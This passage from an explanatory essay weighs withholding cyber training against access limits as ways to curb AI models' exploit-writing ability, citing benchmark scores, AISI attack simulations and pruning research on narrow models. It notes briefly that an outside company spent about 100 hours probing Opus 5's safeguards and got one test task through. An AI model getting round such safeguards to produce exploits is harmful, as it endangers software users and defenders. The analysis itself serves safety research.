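| Finding flaws in open-source software: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| The same test: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Exploiting known Firefox flaws: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
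| The same test: attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Planning and carrying out multi-stage operations | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into complete exploits. Withholding practice would explain this gap well, since finding a flaw overlaps with ordinary debugging, while a complete exploit requires a longer, more specialised combination of steps. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Mowshowitz attributes Opus 5's weakness at stringing exploits together partly to the lack of cyber training.

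But a small difference in how reliably the models complete each step could produce much the same pattern. If a working Firefox exploit took ten equally hard, independent steps, success rates of about 94% and 99% per step would account for the scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The two models also differ in other ways, and the dispute over Mythos Preview shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish what practice a model had, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of withholding cyber tasks. Anthropic later reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests.

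The difference was smaller in AISI's simulated attacks. An early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, in 8 of 10 attempts. In Doing Life, a similar simulation with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. On average, though, it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, which only Mythos Preview had completed. AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once they had access.

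By that measure, withholding cyber practice delayed cyber ability only a little. Anthropic released Opus 5 about three and a half months after it announced Mythos Preview, and some of that gap might have existed anyway because Opus 5 is a cheaper model. The omission also seems to have done little harm to the model's ordinary work. On Frontier-Bench, a software engineering test, Opus 5 more than doubled the score of Opus 4.8 and beat every other model Anthropic compared it with. But the same general improvement apparently also produced much of the cyber ability.

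### Abilities from data that passed a filter

Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that a filter has approved. The Opus 5 results are relevant but don't answer it, because withholding practice on cyber tasks doesn't remove text about security from pretraining. The model could have learned specialised techniques from such text and applied them using its general coding skill.

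Casper and colleagues want researchers to test realistic changes to the training data of leading models. These tests should show how much harmless data a dangerous ability requires, how good that data must be, and whether larger models need less of it. They also ask whether filtering out data from one field can unexpectedly weaken a model's abilities in another. No existing theory predicts either effect well enough to guide developers.

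For cyber tasks, a useful experiment would train two otherwise identical models on general text and code, adding security material for only one. Neither would practise cyber tasks. If both could later complete the same safe simulation, that would be good evidence that harmless data was enough to make the model capable of the task, provided testers also checked for security material that the filter had missed.

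### Narrow models and the skills beneath them

Leaving out general skills is the most drastic option, and it could make a narrow model worse at its intended work. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark demonstrated this in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) with an artificial task in which a complex skill depends on simpler ones.

Each input is a string of 0s and 1s. The first few digits act as switches, and each switch has its own group of digits later in the string. When one switch is on, the network must output whether the number of 1s in that switch's group is odd or even. When several are on, it must do the same for the total number of 1s across their groups.

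The main experiment had four switches, each assigned its own 4 of the remaining 64 digits. The combined task, with all four switches on, therefore depended on 16 digits. Finding them directly is extremely hard. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, and a network that finds only 15 of them does no better than guessing, because the last digit can reverse the answer.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. When training also included the four single-switch tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task, most of them within 200 million examples.

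The simpler tasks probably helped because a network can process each group separately in its first layer and combine the four results in its second. For example, if three groups contain an odd number of 1s and the fourth contains an even number, the total is odd. The network never has to discover all 16 digits at once. Consistent with this explanation, networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and just 19 of 40 succeeded. But they learned faster than networks trained on the combined task alone, so the simpler tasks must also have helped in some other way.

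"Broad" training here meant practice on the four skills that the combined task needed, not on unrelated subjects. A developer with a complete list of prerequisites could train a narrow model on those alone. But nobody has such a list for something like programming, and leaving out a skill that looks irrelevant could make the intended skill much harder to learn. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that some narrow systems work well without broad training. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to learn from a large body of text.

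### Removing skills after broad training

A developer could instead train a general model and then remove the skills it doesn't need. This would be easy if each skill had its own set of neurons, the network's basic computing units. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two separate families of skills. They tried to keep one family's combined task and remove the other's by *pruning*, which here meant deleting the neurons that mattered least to the task they wanted to keep.

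Performance on the wanted task fell quickly as neurons were deleted. A little further training could restore it, but some of the unwanted skill could often be recovered in the same way, even after as much pruning as the wanted task allowed. The two skills shared parts of the network, and how much they shared depended heavily on the network's random starting values.

Michaud and colleagues used a different method to separate the wanted and unwanted skills. They continued training the network on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushed it to stop using whole neurons. They could then delete more neurons without harming the wanted task, and could no longer recover the unwanted skill. So an unwanted skill can be removed from at least some small networks, but deleting the least relevant neurons doesn't guarantee it.

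They then tried more natural tasks. For recognising handwritten even digits, pruning a general network gave better results for a given network size and amount of data than training a small network from scratch. It also beat *distillation*, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. For predicting Python code, pruning the language model Llama-3.2-1B and then retraining it needed less data than either alternative.

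But after enough retraining, deleting random parts of the language model worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method evidently hadn't found a separate set of "Python neurons". Michaud and colleagues also didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so their results are about making good small models and don't show that the models lost unwanted skills.

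For now, the most promising way to build a capable narrow model is probably to train a general one, shrink it and check whether unwanted skills return after a little retraining. But this method can't remove a dangerous ability while keeping a useful one if both depend on the same skills. For example, a model that keeps the writing, layout and arithmetic skills needed to produce genuine invoices will also keep the skills needed to forge them.

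It is also unclear how narrow a strong model can be. Michaud and colleagues argue that if a model's abilities come from many separate mechanisms, it should be possible to transfer only the relevant ones to a smaller model. But if they come from one general mechanism, it may be much harder to build a narrow model that is as strong as a general one.

### Restricting training or restricting access

People who favour restricting training can point to Opus 5's weakness at exploitation and argue that even an imperfect restriction may reduce what other safeguards have to stop. Anthropic let Opus 5 search source code for flaws but blocked it from writing exploits, and expected its cyber safeguards to intervene about 85% less often than those on the more capable Fable 5. Fewer interventions make the model more useful to people who defend software, although Anthropic's choice of what to permit also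 explains much of the drop.

The Decoder reports that AISI increasingly sees cyber ability as a by-product of general progress in areas such as programming and autonomy. If so, a developer would have to hold back much of a model's useful ability to keep its cyber ability low, which is a reason to rely more on testing and access limits.

One example of access limits is Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company describes as two configurations of the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5 for general use. When Fable 5's safeguards detected a sensitive request, they passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests (The Indian Express, *Why, after warning over Mythos risk, Anthropic has launched a version of it in Claude Fable*). Such limits pose a dilemma because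 the same tools help both attackers and defenders (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*).

Access limits can also fail. One outside company spent about 100 hours trying to get past Opus 5's safeguards and completed one of the test tasks, though it found no method that worked generally. Anthropic uses both restricted training and safeguards on Opus 5. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, withholding practice is a reasonable addition if it has few downsides, but access limits have to provide most of the protection.

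Users of an open-weight model can switch off any external safeguards, so restricted training may be the main protection left. But fine-tuning could cheaply undo that restriction, as it could with filtered knowledge, unless attackers had trouble getting the data. If the model was denied practice at combining harmless skills, attackers could probably get the data easily, because harmless tasks can supply that practice. Before releasing such a model, a developer should fine-tune a copy on combined tasks and test that copy for the dangerous ability.
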